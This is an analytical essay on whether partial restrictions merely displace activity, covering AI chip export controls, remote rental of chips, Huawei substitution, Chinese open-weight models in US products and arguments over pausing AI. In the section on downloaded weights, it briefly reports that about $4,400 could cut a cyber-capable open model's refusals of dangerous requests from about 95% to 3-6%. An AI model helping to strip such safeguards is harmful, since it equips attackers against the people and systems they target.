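The ban's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Some of the servers that prosecutors say reached China in April and May 2025 were probably ordered before the ban began. Chinese companies may also have used up stockpiled H20s or rented more computing power abroad, and neither would appear in smuggling figures. To measure the effect properly, a researcher would need monthly sales data from the same dealers before, during and after the ban.

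The chips also suit different uses. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic performance, but Nvidia weakened the H20's arithmetic far more than its memory, so the H20 is better for running models than for training them. Smugglers mostly brought in B200s, which are good for both. If the American government worries mainly about training, a smuggled H100-equivalent does more harm than a legal one did, and the ban could have backfired even at a leakage rate below 1.

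### Why Chinese companies could rent the same chips

Export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology. When a company in Beijing rents a thousand chips in Malaysia, it sends data and receives results, but the chips stay in Malaysia. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing power in this way was not subject to its rules. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley.

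The restriction on buying chips already applied to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they wanted the chips delivered. Alibaba therefore couldn't buy barred chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence. But a Malaysian operator could buy the same chips and rent them to Alibaba. An unrestricted company was then supplying a restricted one, much as Leander's police ran face searches for Austin.

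Sanctions and rules on certain end uses still applied. Shortly before the government acted, Nvidia also imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on overseas cloud partners, according to Downing.

Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips, and there seems to be no comparable estimate of how much computing Chinese companies rented. Total displacement is therefore higher than the smuggling estimate, possibly much higher. Renting is cheaper and more convenient than smuggling, and until the new rule it carried little legal risk.

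### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. Anyone sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Officials will judge each application on its merits.

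Whether the rule covers a customer depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A customer registered in Singapore is covered if its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. The rule also covers indirect access, such as access through a reseller.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of chips at a leading AI company, but enough for the needs of small businesses and university groups.

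Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s to the Singaporean customer and 400 to a reseller that serves a laboratory in Shenzhen. Each contract is under the limit, but together they come to about 14 million units, so the operator would apparently need a licence. The operator may also come to need a licence if it takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

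The operator therefore has to check who its customers are, who owns them and whether they resell. Exporters and chip factories have similar duties. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by choosing not to ask. Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

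Companies don't need a licence for *commercial recommender systems*, which choose the products or videos that a shopper or social media user sees. The Bureau reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can also train language models, and an operator can count the chips a customer rents much more easily than it can check what the customer does with them. This exemption may therefore become the simplest way around the rule.

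The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. If so, some Chinese customers might move to American data centres. American officials could watch them more easily there, so this might count as benign displacement.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be diverted to China. Companies with an American headquarters or parent don't need this licence if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. This exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but still needs one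 to rent a large block of them to Alibaba.

Press reports disagreed about when all this begins. Garekar reported that the rule would take effect after 90 days, but Morrison Foerster's account and the rule itself show that this applies only to some data centres:

| Who | When the rule applies |
|---|---|
| New exports for data centres serving Chinese companies, and new exports to the five countries | Since 19 November 2026 |
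| Shipments already on their way on that date | They can arrive under the old rules until 21 December 2026, if they meet certain conditions |
| Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit | They must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |

The rule is interim, so the Bureau could still change it after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

### Objections and doubts about enforcement

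Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for its companies. Garekar points out that the exemption for American firms creates two tiers of operator in Singapore, because a local company must wait for a licence while Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import the same chips. The American government can answer that it has more control over American firms, and that their reports will help it trace missing chips. But Supermicro is also American, so having an American headquarters does not guarantee that a company's chips won't be diverted.

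Malaysia has more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Analysts warn that tighter scrutiny of AI chips could slow the sector's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), which also gives the investment figure. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out, by SemiAnalysis's count. Some of that is presumably Chinese demand, which the rule is meant to remove, but the other delays and cancellations would hurt customers who have nothing to do with China.

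Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the Bureau gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five. It also questions whether new licences will do more than better enforcement of the old rules would. The question is fair in Supermicro's case, since the sales that prosecutors describe were already illegal. A licence requirement does let officials ask a buyer like Company-1 where it plans to put thousands of servers before any leave the factory, but this helps only if there are enough officials to check the answers.

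The Bureau of Industry and Security has to enforce a rule that it didn't write. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen.

Enforcement also depends on foreign governments. The United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Singapore says it doesn't condone companies using its territory to break other countries' laws. But its home affairs ministry complains that American investigators did little to help with its inquiry into false declarations about servers. Neither government can trace a server from an American factory to a Chinese buyer without the other's records.

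Even good enforcement would leave some ways around the rule. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at every one. This would work well for answering customers' questions, which each site can do independently, but badly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Consistent with this, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them overseas.

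Companies need chips in China to train there, so the rule on renting could increase smuggling. A company that could legally rent B200s in Malaysia had little reason to pay a smuggler twice the normal price for them, but it has more reason to once it can't rent them. The five-country licences are meant to make those chips harder to get, but smugglers could set up their next front company in a country that isn't on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, though probably only after chips have started to disappear there.

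## Chip export controls: domestic chips and open-weight models

Chinese companies that can't smuggle or rent enough Nvidia chips can buy chips designed in China, mainly by Huawei. This substitution could continue even if the United States lifted its controls.

A ban on chip sales can speed up the switch to domestic chips. Suppose a Chinese AI company prefers Nvidia because its software already runs on Nvidia's chips. When it can't get them, it buys from Huawei, and its engineers spend months fixing faults in Huawei's software. The next customer gets a better product, and Huawei can spend the income on its next chip. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory slow the switch, because they limit how many chips Huawei can make, however many customers it has. The United States applies both kinds of control to China, so it has increased demand for Huawei's chips while restricting their supply.

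### The foreign availability test

American export rules include a test for whether a control is futile because buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions for *foreign availability*:

- the buyer's country makes the item or can get it from a third country;
- the source is outside American jurisdiction;
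- the item is of comparable quality, judged by features such as function, performance and service life;
- there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

An exporter can submit evidence and ask for a decision. If the Commerce Secretary finds that all four conditions hold, the government removes the control or grants the licence, unless it has a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. After an override, the President must negotiate with the other supplier's government to end that supply. This might work with an ally that sells a rival product, but China is very unlikely to agree to stop making its own chips.

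For a country such as China, "enough" means enough to meet its military needs, so Huawei might satisfy the quantity condition even if Chinese AI companies still lacked chips. If China's armed forces needed 100,000 H100-equivalents, about six weeks of Huawei's estimated 2026 output would supply them. The decision would then depend on how Huawei's chips compare in quality with the American chip being considered for export. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that Huawei's 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, though it says nobody can verify this. But Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950PR on paper. An exporter would therefore have a much better case for selling China H20s than B300s.

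It isn't clear that an exporter could still force a decision. The test remains in the regulations, but it is based on an older statute whose main provisions Congress repealed in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The 2018 Act only states, as a matter of policy, that controls by one country on widely available items "generally are less effective". A 1996 presidential order had also exempted encryption products from the test, on the grounds that officials couldn't discuss foreign encryption publicly without revealing secrets.

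The test also covers only what is available now. A control may work at first and become futile years later, partly because it gave another supplier a reason to enter the market.

### Satellites and armed drones

In 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites onto its list of controlled weapons. Foreign customers then needed State Department approval to buy an American satellite, or a European one with American parts. A European manufacturer began to offer satellites without American parts. American manufacturers lost share of the world market and blamed the rule. Most commercial satellites returned to the ordinary export rules in 2014. The Congressional Research Service (2018) describes the same dispute about export controls in general. Some critics argue that the controls make American firms less competitive, and others argue that defence should come first.

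The market share could have fallen for reasons other than export controls. Telecommunications companies were cutting their spending after the crash of 2000, and European manufacturers were improving. Customers also order so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can change the shares considerably. The satellites without American parts are better evidence of substitution, because a manufacturer has little reason other than export controls to avoid good components.

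Export controls on drones provide a different kind of evidence. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement between governments, the United States generally refused to export drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Jordan and the United Arab Emirates tried and failed to buy armed drones from the United States, then bought them from China, which is not part of the agreement. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the agreement.

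When a government asks for an American drone, is refused and then buys a Chinese one, the refusal probably caused the purchase. But some buyers would have chosen Chinese drones anyway, because they were cheaper and came with fewer conditions, so counting every Chinese sale as displacement would overstate the effect. The sales also don't show that American policy led China to develop the drones, which its own armed forces wanted too.

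### What limits Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will equal the power of about 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore have under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's range.

The main constraint is *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Epoch's estimate depends on several sources of memory:

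| Huawei chips in 2026 | Source of their memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower, more common memory, which Chinese firms can make |
| 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 |

About a third of these chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Huawei's earlier output also relied on foreign processors, which front companies had ordered from TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the number of these processors at more than 2.9 million. Much of the apparent switch to domestic chips in 2024 and 2025 relied on diverted foreign components.

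With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, similarly puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, even though it assumes that Huawei will make two million chips that year, more than Epoch expects.

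H100-equivalents leave out memory speed, so they understate how useful Huawei's chips are for running models, as they do for the H20. If Epoch's guess of a $20,000 price is right, the better version of Huawei's 950 may match the B300 in memory speed per dollar, but that doesn't help customers who can't get enough chips.

These figures put a ceiling on how much substitution adds to the leakage rate. Suppose the controls kept Chinese companies from buying 4.6 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output. The one-fifth share is a guess, as in the smuggling calculation. If every Huawei chip existed because of the controls, substitution would replace 880,000 of those H100-equivalents, a leakage rate of 0.19. If Huawei would have made half of its chips anyway, the rate is about 0.1. The rate could also be negative, because the controls on equipment and memory may have reduced Huawei's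 output by more than the ban on Nvidia's chips increased it.

Substitution could matter more after 2030. China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits instead. The controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, so Huawei can buy them. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei's first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, though Epoch doubts that stacking will be easy with chips so large and hot.

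### DeepSeek's live traffic

On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek says the chips already handle large-scale traffic from real users. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), gives a median wait of 277 milliseconds before an answer starts, followed by output of about 138 *tokens*, or word fragments, per second.

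That is fast enough for a commercial service. But the wait was short partly because, on average, the system had already processed 97% of the input in this traffic and could reuse the results. The published figures also don't include the share of DeepSeek's traffic that runs on Huawei's chips.

Training a model is harder than running one. Epoch reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) nevertheless expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028. This is compatible with Epoch's forecast, because Huawei could supply most of one company's needs while making a tiny fraction of the world's computing power.

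### Did the controls build a rival?

Many people in China's technology industry date the push for domestic chips to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on its *Entity List* of organizations that need a licence to receive American technology. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) describes the listing as the moment many Chinese companies realized they could lose access to a chip or an operating system overnight. DeepSeek's work is a good example of how restrictions can shift capabilities to others. The company can't buy all the computing power it needs, so its engineers improve Huawei's software, and other Huawei customers can use the published code.

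Evidence also suggests that China would have built its own chips anyway. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, the year before the listing. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, argues that Beijing wants to control every layer of AI technology for its own reasons, including military strength.

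China has also turned down American chips. According to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*, Beijing restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, after the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell it again. In January 2026 the United States eased its licence policy for the better H200. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying China was "rejecting" that chip. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that Chinese customs blocked H200s and officials warned against buying them unless necessary.

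Beijing's own rule kept some Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20, so blaming American controls for all of Nvidia's lost Chinese sales would overstate what the controls achieved. But Beijing might not have restricted purchases without those controls. By 2025 it had seen the United States ban one Nvidia chip after another, and a government that expects another ban has good reason to protect its domestic supplier.

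Both readings are partly right. The controls probably strengthened China's determination to buy from Huawei, although no one can say by how much. They also limited what Huawei could sell, and Epoch concludes that they made its progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive". The evidence for this limit is much better because it is based on counts of chips and memory, while the evidence that the controls affected China's determination is based mostly on timing. For now the limit matters more, but that could change if Chinese factories learn to make enough memory and better processors.

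### Chinese models in American products

Chinese companies have also released many *open-weight models*, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The chip controls restrict Chinese developers' computing power, but their open-weight models are available everywhere, including in the United States. American companies may generally use them, although some government departments have banned them.

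In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation (the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) hosts the report). They had examined three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes what they found:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day.
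- Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognized it.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs.

Chinese models also made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading website for open models. This shows wide interest but doesn't measure use, since some copies may only be tested and a single copy can serve millions of customers.

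Price and quality seem to explain most of this adoption. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company that chooses a model because it is cheap isn't responding to a restriction, so its use doesn't count towards a leakage rate. The chip controls may still have contributed indirectly. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says that China is promoting open models because it is more limited at the frontier.

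Chinese developers have also found a partial substitute for computing power. In September 2026, American security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. If so, these developers used American companies' products to obtain part of what the chip controls had withheld.

A restriction by an American developer can lose its effect in the same way. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Five months later, in September, an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos, according to the chairmen. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, someone could spend an estimated $4,400 to reduce the share of dangerous requests that Zhipu's model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

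### Why downloaded weights escape later controls

A developer can close the account of a company that uses its model over the internet, but a model downloaded to the company's own servers keeps working even if the developer withdraws it or a government bans it. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer for their models, so an investigator would have no invoices to follow. A user can also retrain the model, rename it and build it into another product, as Anysphere did, and the user's customers may never learn where the model came from.

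American export controls can't help here, because they govern what leaves the country and these models come in from abroad. The government could ban further downloads or forbid certain companies to use Chinese models. Companies would mostly comply, but anyone who wanted Zhipu's model for cyberattacks could keep an old copy or get one from somebody else.

The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread through rural American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison seems strained, because DoorDash said that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Old copies also lose value as better models appear, and access to new ones isn't guaranteed. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a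 separate licence, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

The chairmen make 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Other companies could still use the models. The chairmen also propose an AI "bill of materials", which lists the components in an AI product, and a standard for recording where a model came from. These would help honest suppliers and their customers, but a supplier could hide a Chinese model by leaving it off the list, so inspectors would need a technical way to recognize it.

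Another recommendation is to build American open-weight models that can compete on price and quality. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September Congress was already considering a bill to promote such models. Competitive American models would address the reason companies choose Chinese ones, without requiring anyone to trace old copies. But Chinese companies could download the American models too, and the United States would have no way to take them back.

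## Does displacement make partial restrictions pointless?

Opponents of a partial restriction often say that somebody else will do the forbidden thing anyway. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, on ending arms exports in 2002. The result, he said, would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Applied to AI, the full argument runs as follows:

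1. Unrestricted actors can do what the rule forbids.
2. If the restricted actor stops, they will do it instead.
3. What they do will be at least as harmful.
4. The restriction costs the restricted actor something.
5. So nobody should make the restriction.

The strongest argument that displacement makes partial restrictions pointless is that they can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Suppose a careful AI company refuses to build a surveillance system, and a careless rival builds it with no limits on who can search it. The people under surveillance lose the safeguards the careful company would have insisted on. Something similar happened in the early 2000s, when campaigners pressed the Canadian oil company Talisman to give up its stake in a Sudanese project whose revenue helped pay for a civil war. An Indian company bought the stake, and human rights groups had less influence over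 the new owner than over Talisman.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, Decker (2026) applies the argument to AI developers. Monitoring and delays are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. Decker expects that if the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up and companies would take more risks.

The argument can hold even if only some of the use moves, as long as outside uses are harmful enough.

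### Can others do it, and will they?

Someone else can usually do what a restriction forbids, but the restriction is pointless only if they can do it on a similar scale. Leander's police could run some face searches for Austin, but they could hardly have handled every case in a much larger city. Huawei makes AI chips, but far too few to replace Nvidia's. Substitutes may also be slower or more expensive, as smuggled chips are, in which case some buyers will go without.

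It is harder to show that others will act because the restricted actor stopped. Most studies of crime and carbon emissions found that restrictions prevented more activity than they displaced. For AI, there are only individual cases rather than comparable measurements. Even an actor willing to replace the restricted one may keep some of the restrictions, as OpenAI seems to have done in its military contract.

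China is the usual example of an actor that won't stop. Gao Wen, a government adviser, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said American companies should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

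This is good evidence that China would keep going, but not that it would do more because America had stopped. If Chinese companies would build the same systems either way, their work isn't displacement. An American pause could then still reduce the danger, as long as each additional developer adds to it. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If the American developer stops, the chance falls to 10%. The pause backfires only if the Chinese developer becomes reckless enough to raise its own risk above 19%. But if one developer is certain to cause the disaster, stopping the other can at most delay it.

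The belief that others will act can also be self-fulfilling. If two companies each build a dangerous system only because they expect the other to, both would stop if they could trust each other, which is a reason to seek an agreement. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that careful companies and aggressive nationalists follow essentially the same plan, in which each group considers itself the good side and therefore speeds up. Scott Alexander, whom Buterin is answering, does want an agreement. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

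### When the substitute is worse

A less capable substitute may do more harm or less, depending on whether the harm comes from the tool's capabilities or its errors. A criminal who has to use a weaker model for a cyberattack will probably do less damage, but a detective who has to use weaker face-search software may do more, because the software gives more false matches.

The case against partial rules is stronger when use moves to someone less accountable, such as Project NOLA or a neighbouring police force that keeps no record of the searches it runs as favours. Even modest displacement could then do net harm, and nobody has measured the harm per search well enough to rule this out.

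### How a weak rule can lower safety

A partial rule can also backfire without any use moving elsewhere. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two firms that build a product in turn. One develops a general-purpose AI model, and the other is a specialist that adapts it, for example to summarize patients' medical notes. The game has five steps:

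1. A regulator sets a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product or both.
2. The firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer brings its model to safety level b₀.
4. The specialist raises safety to b₁, which can't be lower than b₀.
5. The firms sell the product and divide the revenue.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing. Otherwise, if s is the developer's share of the revenue, their profits are

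developer: s × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

specialist: (1 − s) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. The table sets r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and divides the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety work by developer | Safety work by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
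|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.4 on the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The floor of 0.4 lowers final safety by a fifth, even though the product was already safer than that. The developer knows the specialist will have to reach 0.4 without help, so it does no safety work and earns slightly more. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in business and does the minimum.

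With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone lowers safety. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by doing its usual work. A floor of 0.6 on the specialist alone raises final safety to 0.6, though the specialist only breaks even. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the firms renegotiate their shares after the regulator sets a floor of 0.49, and safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. They also prove that whenever both firms get part of the revenue, some floor just below the unregulated level lowers safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger.

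The stronger rule in the last row doubles safety and raises both profits. Without a rule, an agreement between the firms to do this work wouldn't have held, because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work and gets only half the extra revenue. Once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had promised. A floor on both firms requires them to do the work they would have promised.

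Laufer and colleagues prove that raising the floors for both firms by a small enough amount always has this effect if the firms share the revenue. The developer's floor has to be slightly above its unregulated level, and the floor on the finished product has to rise by twice as much. In the example, if the firms do equal amounts of work, both gain from any final floor above 0.5 and below 1.5. If the final floor were above 2, they would lose money and abandon the product.

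These results depend on customers paying more for safer products. If they didn't, neither firm would do any safety work without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce it. The model also assumes that a regulator can measure safety and that everyone complies. Laufer and colleagues found both effects again when they added performance as a second quality and solved almost 50,000 versions of the game by computer.

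The model gives lawmakers a reason to be suspicious of a mild rule that applies only to the last company in a supply chain. It doesn't support doing nothing, because a stricter floor on the specialist alone also raised safety. It can't show how often use moves to a rival outside the rule, because it includes no such rival.

### Does regulation hand the lead to China?

The drawbacks of a restriction matter most in arguments about national competition. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country couldn't have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to Reuters, as relayed in the Chinese state media article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz had made a similar argument in 2025 against "European-style regulations".

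*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that giving up safety rules to win a race makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more to security than careless deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

There is good evidence that leads are short. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, though this may overstate the change, because two models that both score near the top of a test can't be far apart. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little by racing, but a pause by the leader also does little to delay AI progress worldwide, which supports Abiri's opponents.

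Abiri's evidence on the cost of rules is more mixed:

- IBM reported that new data standards cut the time it needed to clear data for use by about 60%. This is a company's account of its own programme, and it concerns paperwork about data, not safety tests on advanced models.
- Financial firms that completed testing in a British "regulatory sandbox", where they try products under supervision, received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Stronger firms were probably more likely to get in and finish. An academic study that Abiri also cites puts the increase in funding at only 15%.
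- In a survey, 57% of institutional investors called clear regulation the main catalyst for growth in digital assets. Abiri presents this as early evidence on AI regulation, but digital assets are things like cryptocurrencies.
- The median time for American regulators to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and other reforms. This is better evidence that a well-funded regulator can work quickly, but it compares slow regulation with faster regulation, not with none.

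Abiri also accepts that bad rules are expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

The strongest part of the reply is that China regulates its own AI companies. Since August 2023 it has required security assessments for many public AI services, so American companies wouldn't be the only ones burdened by safety rules. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. But that delay also shows that regulation can slow a company by about as much as the whole American lead. China also softened its draft rules before adopting them, apparently to help its developers, and its regulators check partly for political content, which has little to do with preventing accidents.

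On security, Abiri points out that being ahead of China doesn't protect Americans from fake videos or cloned voices, because cheap tools for making them are already widespread. Labels that record where an image came from might help, but companies have been slow to add them voluntarily. This argument is persuasive, although labelling rules also have a displacement problem. OpenAI said its detector recognized more than 95% of images from its own generator after common edits, but a propagandist can use a different generator.

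Abiri's article refutes the claim that any safety rule gives China the lead, but it doesn't show that every rule causes a short enough delay. A year-long halt in training would use up a six-month lead, while two weeks of mandatory testing would not.

People also disagree about how much harm from a restriction is acceptable. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the harm from regulating AI too much minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little, since badly designed rules usually just slow AI unintentionally. This argument is strong if the danger is human extinction, but weaker for a face-search ban, which might leave a murder unsolved and whose benefits are also measured in individual cases.

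### Responsibility when others would act anyway

An actor may have reason not to do something even if somebody else would do it instead. Philosophers often discuss a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. In Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, a Polish translation of an English essay, the scientist agrees that the research would be better left undone but says, truthfully, that someone else would do it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that Glover defends the consequentialist view, on which taking the job is wrong only if the results are worse than those of refusing it.

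Others think people are responsible for their own actions. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues that people can be responsible even for outcomes they didn't cause. If so, "it would have happened anyway" is a weak excuse for someone who did help cause the outcome. Skjerve and Lavik (2019) likewise argue in *Don't Join the Joyride* that people shouldn't drive fuel-hungry cars just for fun, even though climate change results from the actions of a very large group.

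A city has a reason to restrict its police even at a leakage rate of 1, when others run every face search it prevents. The police act in residents' name and spend their money, and residents may not want to take part in those searches. But their not taking part does nothing for the person whose face is searched. Responsibility can justify a restriction that leaves that person no worse off, though it is a poor justification for one that moves the search to someone more careless.

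An actor who carries on because the alternative is worse is also still responsible for its actions. A company in that position should limit the harm it does, admit what is wrong with the work and support a rule that would bind its rivals too. Whether it does so is a useful test of its sincerity. Abiri reports that in 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and warned that state AI rules could undermine national security. Google asked for a single national framework to replace state laws on frontier models. A national framework could reduce displacement between states, but only if it contained real requirements.

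### Delay and the chance of a wider rule

A restriction can be worth making even if all the use it prevents eventually resumes. If it delays wide access to a dangerous capability by a year, there is one less year of harm and defenders have time to prepare. The benefit is small if defenders don't use that time.

Restraint by one actor can also make a rule for everyone more likely. Suppose a city's ban deprives its police of five units of benefit and prevents no harm by itself, while a state law would prevent 200 units of harm. The ban is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the state law by more than 2.5 percentage points.

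A partial restriction might lead to a wider one if the first actor works out the details for others. Irving suggests that a company could first pause on its own terms, which are easy to define because it knows its own teams and projects, and then adapt the definition with other companies and countries. Displacement can also show what a wider rule needs to cover. For example, Washington State's plate-reader law addresses each of the three routes that researchers had documented the year before.

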